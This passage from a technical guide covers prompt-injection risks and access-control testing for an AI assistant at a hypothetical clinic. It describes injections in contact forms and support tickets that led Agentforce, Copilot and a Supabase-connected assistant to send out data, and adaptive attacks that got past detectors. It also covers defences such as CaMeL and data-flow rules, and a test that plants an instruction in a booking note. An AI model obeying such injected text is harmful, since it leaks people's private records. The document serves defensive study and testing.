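The same kind of flaw turned up again in 2026. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, treated instructions entered in a company's public contact form for potential customers as trusted. Researchers used such instructions to have other potential customers' data emailed to them. Text in a SharePoint form could also make a Microsoft Copilot agent email customer data to an attacker. Both companies have fixed the flaws.

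OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, credits Capsule Security with discovering the flaws and treats them as exploited in practice. The entry is weak evidence that criminals used either flaw, because its text is partly AI-generated and Security Boulevard describes only what researchers showed to be possible.

### Detectors and attackers who adapt

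Supabase tried detectors, which are models that read incoming text and flag likely injections, and Microsoft seems to have done the same. Detectors are easy to add because the rest of the application stays the same. Detectors and similar defences looked very effective in early tests, but those tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could revise their text after each failure. One of their methods used a language model to propose variations of an attack, kept the most successful and repeated the process. It got past three detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

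Prompt-based defences did no better. One marks off parts of the prompt with special symbols to help the model tell them apart, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Supabase's warnings around query results are also a prompt-based defence.

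Many of the successful texts looked harmless. One was written as a company policy requiring staff to delete a certain file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A detector that blocked such sentences would also block much ordinary office correspondence.

In the detector tests, the attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage that a stranger emailing a clinic would not have. But human attackers also produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

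False alarms are also a problem, even with recent models. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests detection on web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly flagged 6.5% to 8.8% of harmless pages, depending on how the test presented them. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 17.5% to 22.7%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about two thirds or more. If a clinic received 1,000 letters and booking notes a day, even the lowest rate would mean about 65 false alarms. The rate for these documents may differ from the rate for web pages, so the clinic would have to measure its own.

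*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail on less than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competition. The Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker to test whether the problem was solved.

Their test had 100 scenarios, each with a user's request, some tools and a tool result where the attacker could insert text. The attacker had to make the model call an unrelated tool with the right arguments. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the attacker wanted the model to record blood pressure readings. Sixteen AI agents worked on each scenario in teams, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts in total. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which every attempt failed, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

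| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The bottom three are open-weight models, which a clinic might choose to keep patients' data on its own computers. They do well on ordinary benchmarks but resisted almost none of the attacks.

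As in FraudBench, the score depended on which model played the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario when three older Gemini models were the attackers.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a well-run product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. Most of the requested actions were also harmless, so a model had less reason to refuse them than a request to email out patients' records. In a smaller test with Google's outside defences on, a weaker version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

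An outsider can't normally make 320 attempts on a clinic's assistant and see each result, but they can practise on a copy, as Zenity did with its replica, and send the clinic only the text that worked.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine combinations of defences against more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. In a comparison of models with their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all revealed every embedded secret.

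The only defence that held was a filter in the application's code that checked each answer before the user received it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A clinic would find it harder to write a filter for appointments or diagnoses than for a password, because a model can express them in many ways. The filter would also have to check outgoing tool calls, because the tokens in the Supabase attack left through a database command, which a filter on the assistant's answers would have missed.

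### Fixing the plan before reading the ticket

Other defences assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model and limit what can happen next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

In one of them, plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. Ordinary code then carries out the list and refuses every other call. For the developer's request in the Supabase demonstration, the plan could be:

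```text
1. ticket   = find_latest_open_ticket()
2. messages = read_messages(ticket)
3. show messages to the developer
```

The attacker's text arrives in step 2. Even if it fully deceives the model, no step in the plan reads the token table or writes to the ticket, so the tokens stay in the table.

This protection depends on narrow tools, but Supabase's server offers a general one that runs whatever SQL the model writes. If the plan were only "run SQL, then run SQL again", the model could write the second command after reading the attacker's message, and the plan would permit it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that although the pattern fixes which tools run, untrusted text can still influence their arguments. The plan for a database therefore has to fix the queries as well.

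If the developer asks the assistant to answer the ticket, the plan needs a step that writes a reply to it, and the attacker can influence the reply's content. The reply still can't contain the tokens, because no earlier step fetched them. But if the developer asks the assistant to do whatever the customer needs, the model can't write a useful plan before reading the ticket.

An assistant that answers questions from a database can normally look at the first results and try another query if they don't answer the question. It can't do this under this pattern, because the results don't go back to the model that writes the queries. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess such losses in ten case studies, including a database agent and a customer-service chatbot. They base their assessments on how each design works and don't report measured attack rates.

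### Separating trusted from untrusted data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the fixed list with a program. Supabase recommends it to companies that control their whole system, including the language model. It divides the work between two models:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the program, but never reads untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

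Suppose the receptionist asks the assistant to summarise referral letter 731 and send the summary to Dr Osei. The privileged model could write:

```python
letter  = read_letter(731)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this letter", letter)
send_email(to="osei@clinic.example", body=summary)
```

The privileged model refers to the summary only by the name `summary` and never receives the text. Ordinary code runs the program and puts the summary into the email. An injection in the letter can therefore change the summary, but it can't add a recipient or open another patient's record.

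The recipient in this example comes from the receptionist's request. But if the receptionist asks the assistant to reply to the doctor who wrote the letter, the assistant has to take the address from the letter, where an attacker can put any address. CaMeL handles this by labeling each value with its source and keeping the labels attached as the values move through the program. The clinic can then set a rule against sending patient data to an address taken from a letter unless the address is already in its directory.

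The quarantined model can still leak whatever the program gives it. If it receives the letter and the patient's full history to draft a reply, an injection in the letter could make it slip parts of the history into the draft. The privileged model should therefore give it only the data the task needs, and someone should read the draft before the clinic sends it.

### Rules about where data may flow

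Row-level security determines which rows a user may read. A data-flow rule determines where the contents of a row may go afterwards. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose that databases enforce such rules, and present an early version called FlowGuard. Their rule against prompt injection is

∀o ∈ Q(D), ∀v ∈ D: (v ⇝ o) ⇒ ¬Unsanitized(v).

Q(D) is the result of running a query Q on a database D, and v ⇝ o means that the stored value v contributed to the result row o. The rule requires that nothing unsanitised contribute to any row the model will read. To enforce it, each table has a column called `sanitized`, which is false for anything a user or agent has written until some check changes it to true. For the table of support messages, the rule would be:

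```sql
POLICY OVER support_messages
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

`bool_and` is true only if every contributing row has passed the check. Otherwise the database leaves the result row out. In the Supabase demonstration, this would have kept the attacker's message from reaching the model. It would also have kept out unchecked messages from honest customers, so the developer couldn't have used the assistant to read new tickets.

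The rule is also only as reliable as the check that sets `sanitized` to true. A strict format test can check a date or a phone number, but a person or a detector would have to check free text such as a support message, and detectors fail against attackers who adapt.

The researchers tested FlowGuard's speed but didn't test it against attacks. It added almost no time to most queries in a standard database benchmark. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) reports similarly small delays for a later version on five database systems, including PostgreSQL. That version can also express the rule that records from customer A must never contribute to answers for customer B.

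Both versions check one query at a time, so they can miss data that moves from one query to another. A clinic might have a rule that nothing from the token table may flow into a support message. The Supabase attack read the tokens with one command and wrote them with another. The tokens passed through the model between the two commands, so the second command contained them as ordinary text with no link to their source table.

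*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) addresses hidden instructions by recording every tool call and its result in database tables. Before each new call, code can compare the arguments with everything the agent has read so far. If a call breaks a rule, the agent gets a message that explains the rule and suggests where to find permitted data.

The researchers tested their method on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks with injections along the way. Stopping the agent at its first violation blocked the attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed by 36.2 percentage points. A general warning that the agent had violated a policy reduced it by 10.5 points. With the specific explanation, the share was 6.5 points higher than without any defence, presumably because the explanation also corrected some of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

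### What the measurements show about usefulness

The same study compared the data-flow rules with nine other defences on AgentDyn, all using the open-weight model Qwen3 235B. With the data-flow rules, no attacks succeeded and the model completed 61% of tasks. With CaMeL and most of the others, including two detectors, few attacks succeeded but the model also completed few tasks. The remaining three, including the one that repeats the user's request, let the model complete more tasks but stopped few attacks.

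CaMeL's poor results may be partly due to the benchmark. In one AgentDyn task, an agent has to find a verification code in an email halfway through a purchase, and the same inbox contains an injection. A program written in advance handles unexpected steps like this poorly. A receptionist's requests are often more predictable, so CaMeL might lose less usefulness at a clinic. A newer model might also write better programs than Qwen3 did.

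Summers and colleagues also tested data-flow rules on other benchmarks. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with no defence, averaged over five open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, office work | 560 | −23.7 | +12.7 |
| AgentDyn, shopping, coding and everyday tasks | 560 | −40.9 | +6.5 |
| AgentLeak, private records | 2,000 | −66.9 | Not measured |

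AgentLeak comes closest to the clinic's problem. In one of its cases, the agent can't find a patient called Joyce and returns Jake's records instead. A data-flow rule can prevent this by allowing a Social Security number in the answer only if it belongs to the patient named in the request. But in the study, all users are trusted, so a clinic would still need to check that the user's session permits access to the requested record.

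There are two reasons to be careful with the zero result for AgentDyn. The attack used the same standard wording throughout and didn't adapt to the defence. Some AgentDyn documents also mix information the agent needs with an injection, so a rule about sources can't separate them. For these cases, the researchers had a language model check the text for instructions. This check is itself a detector, and an adaptive attacker might get past it.

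The rules also take work to write. A language model wrote most of them for each task, using a few examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. Some rules were too strict. On AgentDojo, the rules for one model, Kimi K2.5, blocked safe actions and reduced the number of tasks the model completed.

There is little evidence yet on how well defences outside the model work against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of privileges. An attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, and a standard attack 4.2%. This is encouraging compared with the results for detectors, but the study used only one handwritten attack on one weak model, and according to the paper, the attack may simply have been poor.

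The clinic can avoid most of the difficulty in the receptionist's morning summary by having the tool give the model only fields with a strict format, such as times, patient numbers and the names of the clinic's doctors. The web page can display each "reason for visit" beside the summary as plain text, without sending it through the model. The receptionist then has to read the notes rather than a summary of them, which takes a few minutes for a day's bookings.

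## Testing for access to other users' records

A clinic that has built all these checks still has to test them, because one tool without a check can expose every patient's record. The clinic's team can log in as one patient and try to get another's data. Both patients should be fictitious, so that a successful attempt exposes no real person's data.

OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References* (2024), part of its guide to testing websites, recommends testing with at least two users who own different objects. The tester knows the identifiers of each user's objects and doesn't have to guess them.

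In *403 Forbidden?*, El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock tested the method on 100 live websites. They performed the same actions in two accounts on each site at once, then put identifiers from one account into requests from the other. They found 584 endpoints that might need an access check. Servers on 15 sites gave improper responses to 30 of the altered requests. Only 19 of these responses, on seven sites, led to confirmed flaws, so suspicious responses still need checking by hand.

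### Tools, accounts and planted records

The team first lists every tool, its arguments and what determines which record it accesses. The list should come from the application's code, because a model asked to name its tools may leave some out. It should also include other functions that fetch data by identifier, such as the one that loads old conversations.

| Function | Arguments | What selects the record |
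|---|---|---|
| `get_appointments` | `from_date` | The session |
| `get_patient_appointments` | `patient_id`, `from_date` | The model's argument, after a check |
| `search_letters` | `query` | A filter on the search |
| `load_conversation` | `conversation_id` | The browser's request, after a check |

The last column shows the tester what to change. `get_appointments` has no patient number, but the tester should add one anyway and confirm that the code rejects or ignores it.

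Next, the team creates patient accounts A and B with identical permissions, and a test account for a receptionist. The tester who logs in as A should have all of B's identifiers, including the long random ones. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues also assume as a baseline that the attacker already has the victim's identifier. OWASP's *API Broken Object Level Authorization* (2026) warns that attackers can swap random identifiers and tokens as well as plain numbers.

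Each patient then gets a planted record, which is fictitious and contains a unique random value. For instance, the "reason for visit" on B's appointment could be `B-5f0c9e3b71d2a846`. The 16 characters after the hyphen hold 64 random bits, so a model has practically no chance of generating them by chance. Because each value is unique, one that appears in an answer also identifies the row it came from.

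A model may leave out the random value when it summarises an appointment, so the team can also give A and B appointments at unusual times, such as 7:13 and 18:47. A time is weaker evidence than a random value, but it is enough reason for the tester to check the logs. The appointments should be with a fictitious doctor so that they don't take a real patient's slot.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends pairing each attack with an automatic way of detecting success. In its example, the attack asks for John's phone number, and the test counts any series of digits as success. At the clinic, that test would raise a false alarm whenever the assistant gave the reception desk's number, which searching for B's planted value would avoid.

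### Who asks for whose record

The team now tries every combination of person and record. The receptionist may open both records, so the expected results are:

| Who asks | A's record | B's record |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no valid session) | Refuse | Refuse |
| A | Return | Refuse |
| B | Refuse | Return |
| Receptionist | Return | Return |

Each combination needs testing by two routes. On the first, the tester types a request into the chat. On the second, the tester writes the tool call that the model would have written and sends it to the application's code, with the model left out. A short program can run the whole table by the second route:

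```python
ALLOWED = {("A", "A"), ("B", "B"), ("staff", "A"), ("staff", "B")}

for asker in ["nobody", "A", "B", "staff"]:
    for owner in ["A", "B"]:
        call = appointments_call(patient_id=PATIENT[owner])
        reply = run_tool(call, request_from(asker))
        found = PLANTED[owner] in str(reply)
        assert found == ((asker, owner) in ALLOWED), (asker, owner)
```

`request_from` attaches the asker's session cookie, or a made-up one that belongs to no user. The program looks for the planted value instead of an error code because not every server uses the standard code for a refusal, as El Hajj Chehade and colleagues point out.

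The program also fails if A can't get A's own record. Without that condition, a completely broken tool would pass, because it wouldn't return B's data to anyone. OWASP AI Exchange similarly advises confirming that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them.

The tester's direct call has to start at the same point in the code as the model's call normally does, and use the same session lookup and database account. If the tester calls a function further down the call chain, the call may skip the access check.

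Some requests contain no record identifier, so A should also try the receptionist's tools, such as one that lists the day's bookings. AppSec Labs' support chatbot would have failed this test, because an ordinary customer could make it export the full list of users.

### Sessions, switched accounts and planted text

The table assumes fresh sessions and one user at a time. The team should add cases for the other ways in which data can cross between accounts:

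- **Expired sessions.** A logs out, and the tester sends A's old cookie with a new request. The tester repeats this with a session that has timed out and with any delegated token issued before the logout.
- **Switched accounts.** A asks about A's next appointment and logs out. B logs in on the same browser and asks the same question in the same words. If A's planted value appears, the likely cause is a cache or a set of saved notes without an owner.
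- **Simultaneous users.** A and B send the same question at the same moment, many times over, in case the application mixes up their sessions under load.
- **Withdrawn access.** A parent asks about a child's record, loses the right to see it, and asks again.
- **Planted text.** The tester puts a harmless instruction in a booking note, asking whatever reads it to look up B's record. A user who may not see B's record then asks the assistant about the booking.

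For the last case, OWASP AI Exchange advises sending the text in by the route an attacker would use, here the booking form, and confirming that it reaches the model before judging the model's response. If the form cuts notes off after 100 characters, the model may never receive the instruction, so a safe response would not show that the model resists it.

This case needs a different version for the receptionist, who is allowed to open B's record. The tester should ask for a summary of A's booking and check whether the assistant also opens B's record or tries to send anything out.

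### Matching answers to the logs

The answer in the chat window is not enough to show what happened. The application should give every message a request number and write it to the chat log, the tool log and the database log. Suppose A asks for B's appointments. The tester can then compare the logs with the answer:

| Tool and database logs | Answer to A | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No call for B's record | Nothing about B | The model didn't try, so the tool's check never ran |
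| Call for B's record, refused | Nothing about B | The check worked |
| Call for B's record, row returned | Nothing about B | The check failed, and the model withheld the row |
| Call for B's record, row returned | B's planted value | The check failed, and A received the data |
| No call for B's record | B's planted value | The data came from somewhere else, such as a cache |

A tester who reads only the chat can't tell the first three rows apart, although the third is a serious flaw. Different wording or a different model could turn the third into the fourth. OWASP AI Exchange applies the same standard to document search, where a search fails the test if it returns text the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model doesn't use it.

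Monitoring the network from outside won't provide these details. SRLabs' *AI Security*, which describes how the firm tests assistants, explains that a network monitor records what crossed a boundary, while the program that calls the model can record each tool call and its arguments. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends checking that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter the log.

### What a clean result is worth

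The two routes need different amounts of evidence. A check that compares the patient number with the session returns the same result every time, as long as the code and the stored data stay the same. If it rejects A's call for B's record once, repeating that call a thousand times would add almost no evidence.

Trying different inputs is a better use of the tester's time than repeating ordinary calls. Examples include a number with a space in front of it, a list of two numbers, an empty value, and a missing argument. ScopeGate's early bug, for instance, affected only amounts with the special value NaN ("not a number"), so repeating ordinary payments would never have revealed it.

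A model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time, which is why Praetorian sent each of its requests five times. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to report how often an attack succeeds instead of a single pass or fail.

Suppose A asks for B's appointments in 60 separate conversations and never receives them. If each conversation has a probability p of leaking, the probability of 60 clean results is

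(1 − p)⁶⁰.

An assistant has a 5% chance of passing this test if the share of conversations in which it leaks, p, is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the team can therefore rule out only leak rates higher than that.

An attacker who makes k independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of attempts leak another user's record, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The table combines the two formulas. Its last column assumes the true leak rate is the highest rate consistent with the test results.

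| Conversations without a leak | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence | Attacker's chance in 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost certain |
| 60 | 4.9% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 1.0% |

Few clinics will run 300,000 test conversations, and they would have to repeat them whenever the model or the prompt changed. Adding a check to the tool and testing it directly takes far less work.

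The formulas also require the trials to be independent. Sixty requests in one conversation are not independent, because earlier refusals make the model more likely to refuse again. Sixty separate conversations may not be independent either if the application has a cache, since it may generate one answer and return it all sixty times. Each trial should start a new conversation with the cache and any saved notes cleared. Leaks through the cache need separate tests.

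### Why attackers do better than the numbers suggest

Even if the trials are independent, the 4.9% applies only to the mix of requests the team tried. An attacker can drop requests that fail, change those that nearly work, and repeat the best ones, rather than choosing at random from that mix.

Some of the prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested stopped nearly all fixed attacks but hardly any adaptive ones. If fixed attacks succeed 1% of the time against such a defence, a team that runs 60 independent trials has a 55% chance of seeing no leak (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55) and could easily conclude that the defence works.

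OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to assume that attackers know the attacks in the test set. Many tools automatically vary the wording of each attack, but OWASP AI Exchange gives little weight to withstanding these variations, because that mainly shows the system can stop people who are playing around. Where the potential harm is severe, the system has to withstand attackers who make an effort.

According to OWASP AI Exchange, a model's resistance to single messages doesn't predict how it will behave over a whole session, and a restriction that holds in the first message may fail by the tenth. Testers should therefore test long conversations separately and count each conversation as one trial.

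Testing through the chat is still useful. It can reveal caches, saved notes and forgotten tools that nobody thought to call directly, and one planted value in an answer is enough to prove an exposure. But if the clinic wants evidence that A can't get B's record through a particular tool, it should rely on calling that tool directly.

### What the guides cover

OWASP's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema* (2026), part of its web testing guide, describes a direct test in which the tester keeps a session open for each of two users, swaps the session identifiers and parameters in every request, and compares the responses. The application is vulnerable if the responses are the same, contain the same private data, or show that an action on the other user's data succeeded.

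Only the last two criteria are useful for a chat, because a model words its answers differently each time and two responses can contain the same appointment without matching. The guide was also written for requests that a browser sends, but tool calls happen behind the server, where the tester can reach them only with the team's help.

The *AI Testing Guide* is a newer document that OWASP (2025) describes as the first open standard for testing the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its 32 tests cover much more than security, including bias, toxic output and invented facts. The tests for sensitive data leaks, input leakage, the limits of agents' behaviour and violations of plugin boundaries all bear on the clinic's problem, but none of the 32 test titles mentions access to individual records.

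The developer mastepanoski's summary in *owasp-ai-testing* describes the input leakage test as a check for whether one user's input can appear to another. The switched-account case would show this. The plugin test checks whether each plugin stays within the permissions it declares. It could miss the clinic's main flaw, because a tool with permission to read appointments is still within its declared permissions when it reads the wrong patient's appointments.

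A team needs both guides because the web guide describes the exact comparison between two users, and the AI guide covers additional routes that an ordinary website doesn't have, such as instructions in stored text.

### What automated tools find and miss

Some tools automate the comparison between accounts. Autorize, a plugin for the web-testing program Burp Suite, helps testers check authorisation, and ZAP, a similar program, has an add-on for testing access control. Escape's *Access Control* describes a commercial scanner that sends requests as different users and looks for data that the tester has listed as another user's. Planted values would work well in that list. But a scanner that checks only web traffic will miss cases where a tool returns B's row and the model leaves it out of the answer.

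Other tools attack the model with large numbers of prompts. Promptfoo, for example, can check for personal data exposed through an API, a database, a session or social engineering. These checks have to account for who is asking, because giving out a user's phone number is a leak only if someone else asked for it.

Giskard's *Data Privacy & Exfiltration (OWASP LLM 05)* describes a probe that gives the assistant a secret in one conversation and tries to get it back in another. In a test of the clinic's assistant, the first conversation should belong to A and the second to B. If both belong to A, an assistant that remembers its users' preferences could fail the probe even though it is working as intended.

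PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for attacking AI systems, can test whether someone can manipulate an agent into breaking company rules. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says it is a strong aid to human testers but does not fully replace validating the whole system.

### How Quarkslab followed up a scanner's finding

In an audit of a customer's live system, Quarkslab used Spikee, a scanner that sends prompts to a model, with a ready-made set of prompts as a starting point. The application didn't limit how many prompts a user could send, so the testers could collect plenty of answers. To protect the customer, Quarkslab's published account shows the flaws in a lab mock-up, also called FailMed AI.

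One kind of answer looked odd. When a prompt told the model to include an image, the model did so and the chat window displayed it. The testers continued by hand:

1. They worked out that the address of such an image could carry a summary of a patient's medical data to an outside server.
2. They got the model to write a script, which ran in their own browser when the page displayed the answer.
3. They found that the script could read their login token, because the cookie lacked the HttpOnly setting.
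4. They found that conversations had predictable addresses, and that the server didn't check who owned a conversation before returning it.

Together, these flaws let an ordinary user take over an administrator's account. The attacker saved the script in their own conversation and sent the link to an administrator. When the administrator opened it, the script sent the administrator's token to the attacker.

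The scanner had found only the image, and people had to connect it to the cookie and the missing ownership check. Quarkslab considers each flaw modest on its own, but notes that the missing check alone leaked conversations between users, which is serious enough in a medical system.

The two-account test would have found that flaw with a single request from A for B's conversation. It doesn't require prompt injection or depend on how the model happens to answer, so a team with limited time should work through the table before running a prompt scanner. SRLabs similarly starts with configuration and permissions and tests the model last. It follows attacks on the model until they cause a real action or disclosure, because it doesn't count odd output alone as a vulnerability.

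### Limits on the testers

The team needs written permission, even to test its own employer's system. The permission should list the systems, accounts and dates, set a maximum number of requests, and name someone who can stop the test. If a supplier runs the assistant or the database, the clinic may need the supplier's permission too.

Testers should request only records that belong to their own accounts. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues consider it illegal and unethical to access other users' data, even with good intentions. They point out that some earlier testing tools changed identifiers at random, which could have exposed a stranger's record on a live site. At the clinic, adding one to A's patient number could also expose a stranger's record.

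The team can do most of the testing on a copy of the system that contains only invented patients. The copy should have the same model, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system. The team should plant instructions only on the copy, because on the live system a real receptionist's assistant might read and follow them. The team should still run the basic table on the live system with A and B, in case its database account or cache has different settings.

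If a real patient's data appears, the testers should stop at that record. They should note the time and the request number, avoid copying the data, and tell whoever handles privacy incidents at the clinic. *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers attacked AI agents, observes that one concrete example is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. Opening a second patient's record would expose another person and add very little evidence.

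## Telling a real leak from an invented record

People outside the clinic who report an exposure rarely have a planted value to prove it. Suppose a patient tells the clinic that the assistant answered a routine question with the name Martin Oakes, the address 22 Alder Road and an appointment on 7 January at 11:20, none of which belongs to the patient. These details could come from another patient's record, or the model could have invented them without reading any record.

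The details could have come from four places:

- The model may have invented them, because a likely answer to a question about appointments contains a name and a time.
- It may have memorised them from a web page in its training data.
- They may come from the patient's own context, such as an uploaded letter, an earlier message or a saved note.
- They may come from another patient's record in the clinic's systems.

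Only the last case is a cross-user exposure. Revealing a memorised address can still harm the person who lives there, but the clinic's access checks could not have prevented it.

### Observations that separate the explanations

| Explanations | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Invented or memorised | The same details appear in a public text older than the model |
| Invented or own context | The details appear in the material the application sent to the model from the patient's account |
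| Invented or another patient's record | The details match a record that existed at the time, and the log shows that this request received it |
| Memorised or own context | The model still gives the details in a new conversation without the patient's files and notes |
| Memorised or another patient's record | The record is newer than the model's training data, so the model can't have memorised it |
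| Own context or another patient's record | The log shows whose account the details came from |

An outsider can make some of these observations. A patient can search the web or ask again in a new conversation, but can't see the full prompt or the clinic's logs.

People can easily overlook text in their own context that could explain an apparent leak. In *Potential leaked user prompts in weird reasoning*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user suspected that the model's output contained other people's prompts. Cursor replied that the text was probably a hallucination or came from something in the user's project, and sensibly suggested looking for files with example conversations. But Cursor also argued that a leak was unlikely because it keeps users' data isolated, which assumes that the isolation worked when the user was asking whether it had failed.

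Someone may also have put the personal details into the chat on purpose. The ACTION AI Institute, a US research group, studied 20 chatbot plugins for websites and found that eight of them, used by more than 1,500 sites, didn't verify the chat history that the browser sent. Anyone can give such a chatbot a fake earlier message containing a stranger's address, ask it to repeat the address, and take a screenshot that looks like evidence of a leak.

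Asking the assistant where it got the details doesn't help, because a model can't look up which session an answer belonged to unless the application gives it that information. Daily Dot describes a ChatGPT user who received text about an unfamiliar symposium and asked whether it was somebody else's prompt. ChatGPT appeared to admit that it was, but there was no record of a symposium with the people named. Daily Dot concludes that the model probably invented both the text and the admission.

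### How much models memorise

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers got GPT-2, a 2019 model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data word for word. Larger models memorised more. Researchers also showed that a filter that blocks exact copies can let memorised information through in a slightly different form. A web search for the exact wording can therefore miss a memorised record.

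But many apparent cases of memorisation have a simpler explanation. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three models whose training data is public, so they could check what each model had seen. They gave the models the text that came just before an email address or phone number in the training data, in 32 languages, and measured how much of the answer the prompt had already given away. In its basic form, their measure is

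c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|,

where s is the missing detail, p is the prompt, LCS is the length of the longest run of characters that both contain, and |s| is the length of s. If the prompt contains the fax number 555-0142 and the phone number is 555-0143, the prompt already contains six of the seven digits in order, so c is about 0.86.

The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In the successful cases, the average overlap was 0.90 for email addresses and 0.85 for phone numbers, compared with 0.50 and 0.18 in the failures. When the researchers counted only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell almost to zero. These models had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than many current models have, so larger models may well memorise more.

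The same measure is useful for judging a reported leak. If a tester types "what is Martin Oakes's email address?" and the assistant answers with martin.oakes at a common mail provider, the tester has almost no evidence of a leak, even if the address turns out to be real, because the assistant could have guessed it from the name.

### Convincing text from an empty prompt

A fault in an application can make invented text look even more like a leak. *What happens when you send a blank context window?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how a developer accidentally sent GPT-4.1 an essentially blank prompt in April 2025. The model responded with text unrelated to anything the developer had worked on, and the developer wondered whether it was the answer to another customer's request.

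A month later, a researcher reported to OpenAI that its transcription service was returning other people's chats. The texts were coherent, came in several languages and sometimes referred to a user's question. One was a financial analysis of a little-known company in Kazakhstan. The researcher asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without web access, and it replied that it didn't have the figures. The researcher took this as proof that the original came from a real user's chat with web search.

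OpenAI gave a different explanation. The service discarded any recording that exceeded an internal limit instead of shortening it, so the model received nothing and wrote a text from a random start. The researcher then rechecked the company's figures and noticed that most were round numbers, such as 17,000,000, that didn't match public filings. The researcher withdrew the claim and apologised.

As a simple control, anyone who suspects a leak can send the same model several blank or cut-off inputs and see whether it produces similar texts. If it does, the model is more likely to have invented the record, though a leak remains possible.

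### Why repetition does not rule out invention

If three patients independently report that the assistant mentioned Martin Oakes, it is tempting to conclude that he must exist. But models invent the same names again and again. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, using several methods of choosing names. They measured repetition by the probability that two characters, drawn at random from a model's stories, share a first name:

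SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of characters and cᵢ is how many of them have name i. With ordinary prompts, SR averaged 7.3%. That is roughly what one would expect from a model that chose evenly among 14 names. With 14 equally common names, if five people each received one invented patient, there would be a 55% chance that at least two of the patients had the same first name.

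Names in fiction may be more repetitive than names in answers about appointments, and a surname or address would add variety. Still, a repeated first name is weak evidence of a real leak. A list of typical invented names wouldn't solve the problem, because when the researchers banned the most common names, the models began to overuse others.

Agreement between different companies' models doesn't prove that a record is real, because the models can invent the same thing. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports on five models from four companies that each answered about 40,000 programming questions. The models recommended some software packages that don't exist, and 104 of these invented names appeared in the output of all five.

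An answer may also repeat because the application cached it, which can happen whether the patient is real or invented.

Failure to repeat an answer also doesn't show whether the record was real or invented. If a server mixes up two sessions only when their requests arrive within the same millisecond, the person who saw the leaked record may never see it again. OpenAI's safety bug bounty programme requires reports of hijacked agents leaking data to describe behaviour that occurs at least 50% of the time. That standard is reasonable for an attack meant to work reliably, but a rare mix-up between sessions would not meet it.

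### Ranking the evidence

The evidence below runs from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| A plausible name and address | All four |
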